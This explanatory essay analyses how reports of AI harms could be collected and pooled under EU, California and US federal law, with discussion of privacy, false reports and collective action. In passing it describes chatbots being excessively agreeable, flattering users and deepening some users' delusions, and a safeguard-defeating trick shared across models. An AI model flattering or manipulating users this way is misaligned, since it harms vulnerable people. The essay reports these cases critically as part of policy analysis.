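Several public databases already collect AI incidents. Volunteers and editors submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has a monitor that gathers news stories from around the world. These databases are useful for finding examples, but they cover all AI systems and mostly record newsworthy events. One entry describes police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned. Even many entries like this would not show how often the software misidentifies people, because they describe what the police did with it.

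Flaw-disclosure schemes deal with particular systems, usually in the way software companies deal with security holes. Someone reports a flaw to the company, which fixes it and may pay a reward. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending this practice to general-purpose AI, with a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw might affect. Sharing reports matters because developers often train their models in similar ways, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's.

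Dai and colleagues agree that a reporting mechanism should probably borrow much of this, but they object that flaw disclosure normally treats each report separately. The disagreement is partly about which failures matter most. A researcher who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal other people's addresses can show the problem with one good report, but a woman who receives a low salary recommendation has no comparable proof. Dai and colleagues also doubt that a checklist will always be enough. A standard form suits a flaw that an engineer can reproduce, but it would have fit Brooks's three weeks of conversation poorly.

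In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) start from government reporting systems in fields such as public health and transport, and give more attention to how regulators and companies should organise such a system. Dai and colleagues leave open who should run the system and concentrate on what the reports can establish. They see all three proposals as complementary, which seems right, since an expert's flaw report could go straight to the engineers while ordinary users' reports could go to someone who compares them.

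### Legal routes in December 2026

Several laws already give people or companies somewhere to send reports about AI. Few oblige anyone to compare the reports.

| Route | Who can use it | Must anyone look across reports? |
|---|---|---|
| EU complaint (Article 85) | Anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act | No, though the authority must take complaints into account |
| EU serious-incident report (Article 73) | Companies that provide high-risk systems | No, but a neighbouring article requires them to analyse how their systems perform |
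| EU whistleblower report (Article 87) | People who work with AI companies | No |
| California safety-incident report | Developers of the most advanced models, and the public | Yes, a state office must publish a yearly summary |
| Complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | No |
| Lawsuit | People who say the system harmed them | No, but their lawyers have good reason to |

### Complaining in Europe

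The European Commission's AI Office now deals with complaints about most of the best-known chatbots. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made the office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. These should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. National authorities supervise most other systems.

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* says that authorities must take complaints "into account" in their supervision. That wording doesn't oblige them to compare complaints or to give the complainant a decision.

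The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* also asks for a name, contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged breach. Brooks would have needed to explain which rule ChatGPT had broken. The Act bans some harmful forms of manipulation and of exploiting vulnerabilities, so he might have argued that ChatGPT had done one or the other. But a chatbot can be far too agreeable without clearly doing either. Carmita Wood had a similar difficulty with the benefit rules.

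Users also can't use the form to complain that a developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Those duties include reporting serious incidents, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about such breaches through a separate channel. If a developer fails to report a serious incident, an app maker can therefore complain, but the people who experienced it can't do so through the public form.

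The AI Office's powers are more promising than its form. After a complaint, it can demand information, order a company to explain its system and make it preserve data, even before a formal investigation begins. It can also fine a company that refuses. If it received fifty complaints, it could therefore find out whether they all involved the same version and how many conversations there had been in total, a figure most outsiders lack. The office decides whether to look for patterns. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office's preferred first step with developers of general-purpose models is a "technical compliance dialogue". Such talks may get a fault fixed quickly, but they take place between officials and the company.

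Companies will have to report some incidents themselves. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must promptly tell the authorities about serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. The EU kept the article's start date of August 2026 but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the duty has almost nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. In late July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that the Commission had yet to publish its final guidance on these reports, and that only a few countries had told it whom to contact.

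Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring someone to look for patterns, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. But most ordinary chatbot conversations will fall outside the high-risk categories, and the company itself does the analysis. European medical device law is stricter, because manufacturers must tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents, even if no single incident would need a report. A similar rule for chatbots would require companies to report a rise in complaints, although they could still dispute what counted as a rise.

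Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to reports of breaches of the Act. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describes a secure channel that opened in November 2025 for employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to an AI company. They can stay anonymous, and the protection against retaliation covers reports from 2 August 2026 onwards (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). Reports from these insiders could matter a good deal for pooling, because a support worker who closes twenty similar complaints in a week may be the only person who has seen them together.

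Consumer organisations can also sue for groups of people. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), since July 2026 the AI Act has been on the list of laws that allow such collective actions. An organisation would have a practical reason to gather many reports before suing, but it would still need to show that the company had broken the Act, and thousands of customers missing GPT‑4o would not be a breach.

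### Complaining in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a state office to combine reports. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report them too. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. However, the law covers only extreme events, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, so it would not cover a chatbot that flatters its users, even if it affected a million people.

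Another Californian law of 2025, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish the data, but the number may be hard to interpret, because a chatbot that recognises every suicidal user could make more referrals than one that misses half of them. The count also leaves out the cases in which the safeguard failed, which are the ones users or their families are most likely to complain about.

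The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accepts complaints about any company. It stores them in a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, but it doesn't resolve individual cases. In 2025 the magazine WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT. Most were about everyday problems such as cancelling a subscription, and a handful described delusions or similar crises, so sorting the complaints by company would have shown mainly a billing problem. In September 2025, the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It can order such studies whether or not people complain, and no rule sets how many complaints should lead to one.

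Plaintiffs' lawyers have a strong reason to look for similar cases. They can ask a judge to order the company to hand over internal documents, including earlier complaints, to show that it knew about a danger. Discrimination cases about algorithms have often been class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Dai and colleagues observe that such cases often start with one person's experience, even though the legal concept of discrimination depends on comparing groups.

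A class action works best when the same conduct harmed everyone in much the same way. That might be true of a biased hiring tool, but it is harder to show for people who became delusional during very different conversations, so these families have mostly sued separately. Companies can also make joint cases difficult. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American users sent most disputes to individual arbitration, a private alternative to court, and ruled out class actions. A settlement may leave the documents secret. Lawsuits are also slow. The sub-postmasters won in 2019, twenty years after Horizon was introduced.

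### Privacy, money and false reports

People often have to give up some privacy to make a useful report. Someone who complains to the AI Office about a breakdown may have to disclose psychiatric details under their name. The office promises confidentiality, but a company usually has to see the evidence against it to defend itself. The privacy statement for the channel that app makers use allows this disclosure and says the Commission will keep personal data for ten years after it closes a file. An administrator could publish only totals and remove names before analysts see the reports, but full anonymity would make follow-up questions harder and invite false reports.

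False reports are a serious risk. A rival company or an angry fan club could use a chatbot to write thousands of complaints in different styles, and an administrator who checked only for repeated wording would miss them. Requiring an account or proof of use would make this harder, but it would also exclude someone like Suzanne Adams, who had no account. Paying for confirmed problems, as some security schemes do, might bring in more reports, but it would give people a reason to look for whatever paid best.

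Outsiders also need funding that lasts for years, because a reporting mechanism that shuts down can't detect later changes. Foundations pay for many outside investigations, and Dai and colleagues warn that the groups behind them often disappear. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped delivery workers check their pay, no longer exists. Developers can afford to keep a mechanism running, but they may not want the results. A fault that makes users stay longer may be profitable, and competitors and lawyers could quote a public count of complaints. A law could partly address this by making developers pay for an administrator they don't choose.

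### Reporters who never meet

Carol Hanisch wanted women to act together, not to supply better information to the people in charge. In a reporting mechanism, the administrator compares the reports. The people who submit them may never learn that anyone else had the same trouble, and they remain informants in Medina's sense.

Dai and colleagues care about more than information. They argue that people who live with AI systems should be able to object to those systems after a company releases them, just as people under a democratic government must be able to object to what it does between elections. They suggest that combined reports could even help form what the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau called the general will, or what a people wants for the common good.

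People who file reports decide nothing, and an administrator can ignore them. Keeping them apart makes their reports better statistical evidence, and Rousseau might have approved. He argued in *The Social Contract* that well-informed citizens would find the general will more reliably if they didn't communicate before voting, because factions distort the result. But those citizens then made the law themselves.

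The Post Office ignored the sub-postmasters, who made progress only after they organised. The women who threatened to picket a restaurant over a group member's unpaid wages also succeeded by acting together, whereas a reporting mechanism would have recorded a single complaint.

People who never meet also lose the chance to turn the discussion to a problem nobody had asked about. Farley's students set out to discuss their jobs and ended up discussing sexual harassment. An administrator may count complaints about pay accurately and still not notice what else the complainants have in common. A message telling Jim, the sign-maker, that his report matched 300 others would have been a poor substitute for talking to Brisson.

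Many people will still prefer only to report. Someone who has just left a psychiatric ward may not want to join a campaign, and a person who found one wrong tax deadline does not need a support group. After people write their own account, the form could ask whether they want to hear from others who reported something similar. Moderators would have to check who was joining, as the Human Line Project's moderators do. A developer has little reason to introduce its unhappy customers to one another, so a union, charity or other outsider would probably have to make the introductions.
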